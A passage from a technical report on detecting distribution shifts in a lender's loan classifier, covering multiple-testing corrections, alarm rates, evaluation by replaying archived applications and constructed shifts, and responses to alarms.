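The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

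1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/1,225, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its limit, and flag that pair and every pair before it.

If 20 pairs pass, the limit for the twentieth is about 0.0008, compared with 0.00004 under Bonferroni. On average, at most 5 percent of the flagged pairs are false alarms if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain positive ways. A version that holds under any dependence divides the limits by about 7.7 for 1,225 pairs, which removes much of the advantage over Bonferroni when few pairs have changed.

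*Identifying the Complete Correlation Structure in Large-Scale High-Dimensional Data Sets* (2023) argues that limiting the chance of even one false positive is unnecessarily strict when the goal is to map correlations. That makes sense for an analyst exploring the data after an alarm, but it is less convincing for the alarm itself. If nothing has shifted, every flagged pair is false, so the procedure still has to keep the chance of flagging any pair at 5 percent.

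Shared attributes cause a further problem if the scan uses raw distances. When only the device distribution changes, all 49 pairs that include device change too. Those 49 correct discoveries can lead the procedure to accept another two or three false ones among pairs that don't include device. The lender could reduce this problem by testing only for changes in dependence, or by treating each attribute's pairs as a group. *Large-Scale Global and Simultaneous Inference* (Cai and Sun, 2017) reviews methods for grouped, hierarchical and dependent tests.

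### Alarms per month

Suppose the lender runs the scan every day and tests each table once. With no shift and no correction, a threshold of 0.05 produces this many false alarms:

| Daily scan | Tests | False alarms per day | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 50 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 61 | 1,840 |
| Triples | 19,600 | 980 | 29,400 |

With a correction that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent per scan, each of the three scans has a false alarm on about 1.5 days a month. If the windows don't overlap and the scans are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79 percent. To have only one a year, the lender would have to lower the daily rate to 1/365. For the cell that grows from 1 to 2 percent, the lower rate raises the number of rows required from 9,400 to about 11,300.

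Overlapping windows make the alarms harder to interpret. If the current window always covers the last 30 days, two successive daily scans share 29 days of data, and one week of data that is unusual by chance can keep triggering the alarm for a month. According to Alibi Detect, ordinary tests don't account for the resulting correlation between scans, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. With its detectors for continuous use, the operator chooses the average run length before a false alarm, and the detector sets its threshold by simulation. The simulation ideally needs about ten times as many reference rows as the chosen run length.

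Even after the correction within each day, about five of 500 days of random data would have a p-value below 0.01. When reviewing past data, Wong and colleagues therefore also correct across days, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the daily p-values from their shuffling test.

Separate daily tests also waste data, since each one forgets what came before. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review methods that accumulate evidence over time, including CUSUM, which Roy and colleagues used for error gaps. The standard measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. For long run lengths, no method can have an average delay, in its worst case, much below:

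delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I

I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence for the change in each new row. When a cell grows from 1 to 2 percent, I is about 0.0039. With one false alarm per million rows, the delay is about 3,500 rows for one cell. If the lender monitors all 30,625 cells and keeps the same overall false-alarm rate, the delay rises to about 6,200 rows. That is well below the 9,400 rows in the earlier calculation, partly because this formula assumes that the lender knows both the old and new shares in advance.

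The average run length doesn't guarantee that a reported change is real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing ever changes, a monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator who waits for the first alarm and then reads the list of reported changes will then find only false discoveries, even if the wait averages 10,000 observations. So no such monitor can limit the false discovery rate for every rule about when to stop and read the list.

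They propose instead to limit the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. If the lender expects to run its scan for a year and will accept a 10 percent false discovery rate at the end, it sets the limit at 0.1/365 per day. This limit also guarantees an average run length of at least 3,650 days. Their method works for dependent streams, such as pairs that share attributes, as long as the evidence for each stream remains valid when the decision to stop also depends on the other streams. They also note that identifying which streams changed can take more evidence than raising a general alarm.

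### Very large windows

An operator with millions of rows can instead get alarms for shifts too small to be worth investigating. With a million applications in each window, a scan of 30,625 cells has 80 percent power to detect a cell that grows from 4.00 to 4.16 percent of applications. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of applications in that cell and 5 percent of all others. The growth then adds only 0.04 percentage points to overall error.

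A minimum effect size prevents such alarms. The lender can derive one from the largest increase in error it is willing to ignore. If the error rate within each cell stays fixed, then:

change in overall error ≤ distance × (highest cell error − lowest cell error)

If cell error rates are between 5 and 30 percent, a shift in a table whose distance is below 0.02 can raise overall error by at most half a percentage point. If the lender can tolerate that increase, it can ignore every table below 0.02.

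A minimum distance of 0.02 is only a useful filter with enough data. For a pair with 25 cells, chance alone produces an average distance of 0.02 at about 19,000 rows per window, so with smaller windows the minimum would exclude almost nothing. It is safer to require that the data rule out distances below 0.02 than to check only whether the estimate is above 0.02.

A minimum distance also hides shifts in small groups. If only 0.5 percent of applicants used the outdated form and all of them switched from computers to phones, as in the earlier example, the distance for form and device would be only 0.01. Lenders that care about particular small groups need a separate rule for them.

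### Computing, storage and people

Counting pairs takes 1,225 steps per row, compared with 50 for single attributes. For two windows of 10,000 rows, that is about 25 million steps, or a quarter of a second at 100 million steps a second. Repeating the count for 1,000 shuffles takes about four minutes for pairs and over an hour for triples. Counting only the shuffled current window roughly halves this time. Shuffling doesn't change the total in each cell, so the program can get the other window's counts by subtraction.

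Wong and colleagues also describe the shuffles as the bottleneck, and they stop them early when the result is clearly not significant. If 30 of the first 100 shuffles score better than the real data, the p-value is probably between 0.21 and 0.39, so the other 900 are unnecessary. On most days nothing has happened, so most scans end early. Wong and colleagues also search step by step, which reduces the number of rules scored from more than 30,000 to 495 for 50 attributes with five values each, but is likely to miss shifts that leave the single attributes unchanged.

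Published running times are scarce. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering* (2023) says that developers of drift detectors treat speed as secondary to accuracy and have no benchmark for it. In the Trendyol study by Pullu and colleagues, joint tests took from nine to about 500 times as long per bucket as column-by-column tests, though the tests ran on different amounts of data.

Pair counts take little storage. Daily counts for 30,625 cells take up about 45 megabytes a year at four bytes each, and the lender can add days together to form any window. Triples would take about 3.6 gigabytes a year. But the lender would still have to keep the rows, because it can't shuffle whole applications or create new bins from counts alone.

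Paying analysts to check alarms costs more than either. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, an uncorrected daily scan of pairs creates 20 hours of work each day. Even with a correction, one real change in device may flag 49 pairs, so the scan should group them before an analyst reviews them.

Small cells also raise privacy problems. With 1,000 applications and 125 equally likely cells per triple, about a tenth of the cells hold fewer than five people. If a dashboard shows that the only applicant from a small branch who used the outdated form was in the lowest income band, a colleague who knows who that applicant was learns their income band. Hiding small counts helps only partly, because a reader can often recover one hidden count by subtracting the others from the total. Adding random noise to the counts protects people better but makes small shifts harder to detect.

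Privacy rules can also remove attributes needed for monitoring. Wong and colleagues mention that American health-privacy regulations sometimes keep the hospital identifier out of emergency records. Without it, their third version can't detect when a new hospital has joined, so for such data they recommend the second version with a recent baseline.

### Shortening the list

The lender doesn't have to scan all 1,225 pairs. With a shorter list, computing and analyst time fall almost in proportion to the number of pairs, but the amount of data needed falls much less. With 50 pairs, detecting the cell that grows from 1 to 2 percent takes about 7,200 rows instead of 9,400.

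The lender can skip cells below a minimum support. A minimum of 1 percent would remove all the triples in the example, whose cells hold 0.8 percent each, and none of the pairs. In real data with uneven bins, a minimum can still leave many subgroups. DriftInspector had 192,099 to track in the Adult census data. The lender should apply the minimum to both windows combined, because a minimum based on the reference window alone would drop new combinations. With either choice, rare groups are not monitored.

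Another option is to scan only pairs of attributes that interact in their effect on the classifier's error rate, since a shift that preserves both marginals changes average error only through such an interaction. This targets harm directly, but it needs labels for past data, and the estimates are noisy. With the standard error of about 4 points from the earlier example, about 60 of the 1,225 pairs would show contrasts of 8 points or more even if none interacted. The list also reflects the classifier's past errors, so it can omit a pair that begins to interact only after the relation between inputs and labels changes.

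Domain experts can choose which pairs to monitor without any labels. A credit officer may know that brokers in one region submit applications by phone, or that one product attracts a particular age group. Alarms on such pairs are easy to interpret. But a failed database join can scramble two columns that no expert would have listed.

The lender can also run one joint test every day and scan the pairs only after an alarm. According to NannyML, a single summary number lowers the risk of false alerts but is harder to explain. The follow-up scan helps explain an alarm by showing which pairs changed. If nothing changes, a joint test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate triggers the scan only once or twice a month. The scan still needs a correction for multiple tests, because without one it would flag about 60 unchanged pairs alongside a pair that had really changed.

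This approach loses sensitivity to small changes in a few pairs, because the scan doesn't run if the joint test misses them. In the earlier example with ten yes/no attributes, MMD usually missed a moderate shift in region and device, while the chi-square value for that pair was 46. A value of 23 would have been enough to detect the shift, even after a correction for 1,225 pairs.

Halme and Koivunen discuss a related problem, in which an operator can't observe every sensor all the time. Observing fewer sensors slows detection, but choosing them based on earlier data can limit the delay. The lender could likewise scan a fixed list of important pairs every day, add any that looked suspicious the day before, and scan all 1,225 once a month. The monthly scan can use a whole month of applications, so each cell would hold about 30 times as many as in a single day's data. But a shift in an unlisted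 pair could go unnoticed for up to a month.

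## Finding out whether combination monitoring adds anything on a given system

To judge whether a pairwise scan is worth running, a lender can replay past applications from its own archive through several monitors and count the harmful incidents that only a combination monitor would have caught in time. Published experiments are less relevant and can't settle this for a particular lender, because they use other organisations' data and in most of them the researchers made the shifts themselves.

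### Replaying past applications

The replay needs each application exactly as the classifier received it, along with the classifier's predictions and the outcomes that have emerged since. If someone has repaired a faulty income column in the archive, the replay will not show the fault.

1. List the incidents before running any monitor. Repair logs and customer complaints supply some. Error rates by month and subgroup, computed from the labels that have since arrived, supply others. A list based only on alarms from the existing single-attribute monitor would leave a combination monitor nothing to catch on its own.
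2. Mark the quiet periods, when nothing is known to have changed, and divide them into a tuning half and a checking half.
3. Run single-attribute tests, a joint test such as MMD and a pairwise scan on the same windows. The single-attribute tests should include one on the classifier's scores.
4. Set each monitor's threshold so that all three have the same false-alarm rate in the tuning half, then compare their rates in the checking half.
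5. For each incident, record when it began, whether accuracy fell by more than the lender tolerates, and when each monitor first raised an alarm.

Suppose the lender accepts one false alarm per 100 days and has 400 quiet days for tuning. It sets each monitor's threshold just below that monitor's fourth-highest daily score. Over another 400 quiet days, it should expect about four alarms from each monitor, though anything from one to eight would be normal.

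The check matters because a threshold may not perform as intended on new data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen for harmful content, set thresholds on replayed streams without drift and allowed a false alarm in 30 percent of them. On 90 drift-free streams, its monitor raised 14 false alarms, well below the 27 allowed, but one competing method exceeded that limit.

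Too few quiet periods also make a threshold unreliable. Pullu and colleagues set their threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 29 quiet windows, and one window that scored about 20 times the average largely determined it.

### What counts as a catch

An alarm is only useful if it comes early enough. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, count an alarm as correct if it falls between these two points:

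start of the shift − allowed lead, and end of the shift + allowed delay

The allowed lead is zero for constructed shifts, because nobody can detect them before they begin. It should be longer for real incidents, since the recorded start may be the day someone noticed the problem. Measuring from the end of a gradual shift can understate the delay, because a lender may lose money throughout the transition. The lender could instead measure from the point when the error rate first exceeds its tolerance.

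The allowed delay should depend on how soon labels arrive. If labels take six months, an alarm after 28 days still comes five months before them. The same alarm would be useless for card fraud where labels arrive after a few days.

Cerqueira and colleagues also count several alarms within one window as a single detected episode. The lender needs this rule because a change in device alone can flag all nine pairs that include device. Cerqueira and colleagues leave missed shifts out of the average delay, so they recommend reading it together with the share of episodes detected.

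Some alarms will fall in the right window by chance. At one false alarm per 100 days, a 28-day window has about a 25 percent chance of containing at least one, so a monitor whose alarms were unrelated to real shifts would still appear to catch about five of 20 incidents. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, the GMA detector caught 97 to 100 percent of the shifts, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms were correct. The lender should therefore count a catch by the scan only if the flagged pair includes an affected attribute. A joint test does not identify attributes, so its catches are harder to verify.

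### A worked example

Suppose the lender replays four years of applications and finds 20 harmful incidents and 12 changes that did no harm. Six of the records might look like this, with the day of each monitor's first alarm:

| Event | Accuracy fell? | Single-attribute tests | Joint test | Pairwise scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income arrives in thousands | yes | day 1 | day 1 | day 1 |
| Failed lookup leaves employer blank | yes | day 1 | day 4 | day 1 |
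| Faulty join scrambles device | yes | none | none | day 2 |
| Large northern employer closes | yes | none | none | none |
| New broker sends young phone applicants | no | day 9 | none | day 5 |
| Older applicants in the north switch to phones | no | none | day 12 | day 6 |

The full count, with a limit of 28 days, is:

| Monitors that raised an alarm in time | Harmful incidents | Harmless changes |
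|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute tests and a combination monitor | 12 | 5 |
| Single-attribute tests only | 2 | 1 |
| A combination monitor only | 1 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The scrambled device column is the only harmful incident that a combination monitor caught and the single-attribute tests missed. If the lender replaced the single-attribute tests with a combination monitor, it would catch that incident but miss two others, so it would have to run both kinds of monitor to catch all three. Running both would also add four alarms about harmless changes.

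When several monitors run together, their false alarms add up too. For a fair comparison, the lender should split the false-alarm allowance between the single-attribute tests and the scan, for example one false alarm per 200 days each, and compare the pair against single-attribute tests that have the whole allowance. If the stricter threshold makes the single-attribute tests miss one of their 14 incidents, and the scan misses it too, the advantage of adding the scan disappears.

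One unique catch in 20 incidents is a rate of 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Without the faulty join, the count would be zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. At that rate, 20 incidents would include no unique catch about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To bring the upper limit down to 5 percent, the lender would need 59 incidents without a unique catch, which would take about 12 years at five harmful incidents a year.

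An incident that only the joint test catches also needs a closer look, because the single-attribute tests may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. In *FMMO* (2026), which describes a framework for monitoring models, a single-attribute detector missed a small shift in age that raised the classifier's false positive rate. If a joint test had caught the shift, that would have looked like evidence for monitoring combinations, although a more sensitive test on age might also have caught it. The lender can rerun the single-attribute tests on a larger window and check whether the relation between the flagged attributes changed.

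### Adding constructed shifts

With so few real incidents, the lender can add artificial ones by resampling labelled applications by cell, which keeps each application's real outcome. From a large pool with 25 percent in each cell of region and device, the lender draws 400 northern phone applications, 100 northern computer applications, 100 southern phone applications and 400 southern computer applications. Each region and each device still makes up 50 percent of the sample. The pool should be large enough to avoid duplicates, and none of its rows should appear in the reference window.

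Other attributes may still shift. If northern phone applicants are younger than average, the new window will contain more young people, and a test on age may detect that. To hold other marginals fixed as well, the lender can use a method called raking:

1. Give each row a weight equal to its cell's new share divided by its old share, here 1.6 or 0.4.
2. For one attribute, multiply the weights by one factor per value so that the weighted shares match the reference window.
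3. Do the same for every other attribute whose marginal should stay fixed, and repeat the cycle until all of them match.
4. Draw rows with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The adjustments use one factor per attribute value, so they mostly preserve the new relation between region and device. Resampling can't create a combination that never occurred, and it keeps error rates within each cell roughly the same. To simulate a change in who repays, the lender has to alter some labels.

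Permuting one column, the other way to hold the marginals fixed, can make the labels doubtful. A shuffled row may pair "phone" with the outcome of someone who applied by computer, and nobody knows whether a real phone applicant with the same other attributes would have repaid. If the permutation is simulating a faulty join, the labels are still right, because only the recorded device is wrong. Permutation therefore simulates recording faults well but a changing population poorly. It also has no effect on attributes that were already unrelated.

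The trial should include a range of shift sizes. Pullu and colleagues recommend following up the Trendyol study by changing from 0.5 to 10 percent of labels in seven steps, with repeated random draws. For shifts in the inputs, the lender could use total variation distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in cells that hold 2, 10 and 25 percent of the data, skipping any distance that is impossible with the marginals fixed. Shuffling a random third of a column produces about a third of the distance that shuffling the whole column would.

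Increasing the size of a shift step by step also shows how large it must be to cause harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* did this with a model fitted to a survey of mental health in technology workplaces. The researchers gradually weakened the link between reporting that a condition interferes with work and seeking treatment. In 50 repetitions, the classifier's precision fell below the chosen limit of 0.70 when the link was on average 33 percent weaker, with a 95 percent range from 21 to 44 percent. In one run, precision dipped below the limit at 15 percent and then recovered, so the repetitions counted a fall only after three low values in a row.

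The trial should also include harmless shifts. The lender can apply the same change in cell shares to a pair of attributes whose interaction contrast is close to zero, so that average error stays the same. An alarm is then correct about the shift but useless to the lender, which should count it separately from false alarms in periods without a shift.

Each setting needs many draws. With 200, the margin of error for a detection rate is at most 7 percentage points. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once, and even their best result, 20 of 21 affected buckets detected, is compatible with a true rate from 77 to 99 percent. More draws still only measure how often a monitor detects a shift that has happened, so the frequency of such shifts has to be estimated from the incident record.

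### A framework for injecting shifts into real data

Cerqueira and colleagues offer a ready-made procedure for the artificial part of the trial. They shuffled a real dataset to remove any existing drift, chose a random starting point, and then changed either every later row or each later row with a gradually rising probability. They repeated this 50 times for each of four kinds of shift on seven datasets, and compared 14 detectors.

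A detector's settings were chosen using six of the datasets, and the detector was then tested on the seventh. Most detectors did better with these settings than with their defaults. A lender with several loan products could likewise tune a detector on some of them and test it on another.

None of their four kinds of shift isolates a change in how attributes occur together. One drops rows from a chosen class, one relabels a class, and one drops rows in which a chosen attribute is above its median. The fourth, "feature permutation", rearranges whole columns, so that incomes might appear under "age", rather than shuffling the values within a column. This usually changes the marginal distributions drastically, and ABCD(X), a detector that monitors all the inputs together, reached an average F1 score of 0.98 on the abrupt version.

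The same detector scored only 0.02 when an attribute lost every value above its median. A single-attribute test would probably have detected this shift easily, but the benchmark did not include one.

The lender would also have to adapt the procedure to its own conditions. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes labels arrive immediately and that shuffling removes all patterns over time. The shuffled data has no seasons or weekly cycles, so false alarms will probably be rarer than in practice. Their classifier also keeps learning from the shifted rows, so a rise in error may fade by itself, whereas the lender's classifier stays the same until someone retrains it.

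### Comparisons that favour one side

Combination monitoring should be compared with a monitor that tracks error for each attribute value separately. A subgroup monitor will look good beside one that tracks only overall error, as in the DriftInspector experiments, but that comparison can't show whether combinations add anything beyond single attributes.

The choice of shifts matters just as much. If every injected shift preserves the marginals, single-attribute tests on the inputs can't detect any of them, so their failure is known before the trial runs. Singh did the opposite and shifted only age, by up to 20 years. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected up to 90 percent of the shifted days, a window classifier at most 46 percent, and MMD almost none.

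Singh's detectors also had unequal false-alarm rates. With batches of 200 rows, MMD raised no false alarms in 30 days, so it could have used a looser threshold. The listed preprocessing steps do not include putting the columns on a common scale. If the columns were not scaled, a census column with values in the hundreds of thousands would dominate the distances between rows and hide a change of 20 years in age. MMD's poor result may therefore be partly due to how it was configured.

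All the monitors should receive the same rows and input columns, without the label column that complicated the Trendyol results. Tuning thresholds on the evaluation period favours the method with the most settings to adjust. This is usually the combination monitor, because its bins, pairs and kernels all have to be chosen.

### Reports from the field

A limited search of research preprints found no count of incidents that only a combination monitor caught in medicine, fraud detection or advertising. The search did not cover medical databases or the news, so such counts may exist. In medicine, they may be scarce partly because few products have systematic monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

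The closest evidence comes from *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes a system for checking training data at Meta. The paper, which draws partly on informal interviews with engineers, states that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, for example when a typo corrupts a text field. If that holds elsewhere, single-attribute tests should catch most such bugs. But engineers can only describe the bugs they noticed, and a bug that left every column looking normal would be the hardest to notice.

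The same paper warns that some pipelines have tens of thousands of features, many of them highly correlated, and that checking each one independently and in the same way leads to false alerts. So relations between features can help reduce alarms even where few faults require a combination monitor to detect.

### What to do after an alarm

The data pipeline is the first thing to check, because a fault there is often quick to repair and retraining could make the problem worse. If a faulty join has scrambled the device column, retraining on the new data would produce a classifier that ignores device. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists automated retraining among current practices. It also describes techniques that use context to judge an alert's cause, severity or validity.

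*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, describes an alert that needs context to interpret. A model predicts which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the logs that feed it. This triggers an alert on the page-visits feature, but the alert alone can't show whether younger users lost interest or the logging failed. An engineer would have to compare the logs with another record of visits and check whether the drop began with a software release.

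When a pairwise alarm fires, checking the other pairs can help identify the cause. If device has lost its relation to region, age and income, the device column has probably been scrambled. If only the relation between region and device has changed, the cause is more likely to be a campaign, a new broker or a real change in how people apply. The lender can also compare a few dozen flagged rows with the original applications.

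If the data are correct, the lender next needs labels from a random sample of the flagged cell to find out whether the classifier is making more mistakes. The sample should be new, because the rows that triggered the alarm may be unusual by chance. If the cell's error rate used to be 10 percent, about 70 labels give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. While repayment outcomes are pending, missed early payments can serve as a provisional label.

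For clinical models, Dolin and colleagues propose that once their two tests have found a shift and a drop in performance, the operator identifies the affected subgroup, collects labels there and recalibrates the model. For the lender, the right response depends on what the labels show, much as it did in the employment example from West Virginia and Maryland:

- If the error rate in the cell is acceptable, the lender can leave the classifier alone and add the new mix of applications to the reference window.
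- If the cell has only become more common, the lender can retrain with more weight on it, provided the recorded attributes can separate good borrowers from bad ones there.
- If applicants with the same attributes now repay less often, the lender needs new labels. A few hundred may be enough to correct the predicted risks in that cell, while retraining the whole classifier usually takes many more.
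- If the combination is new and has no labels, loan officers can decide those applications until outcomes arrive.

Restricting the classifier creates more manual work when the cell is larger. In the running example, loan officers would have to decide 400 of every 1,000 applications if they took over northern phone applications, and 20 if they took over applications on the outdated form.

Updating the classifier continuously would avoid these decisions, but Dolin and colleagues warn that these models can follow random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing, which may widen the gaps for under-represented groups. Keeping each update as a separate version makes it possible to test it on the flagged cell and on everyone else before release, and to go back to an earlier version if necessary.

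Finally, for each incident, the lender should record the cause, the affected cell, the change in error and the date each monitor raised an alarm. With five harmful incidents a year, these records will slowly narrow the wide interval from the first replay.
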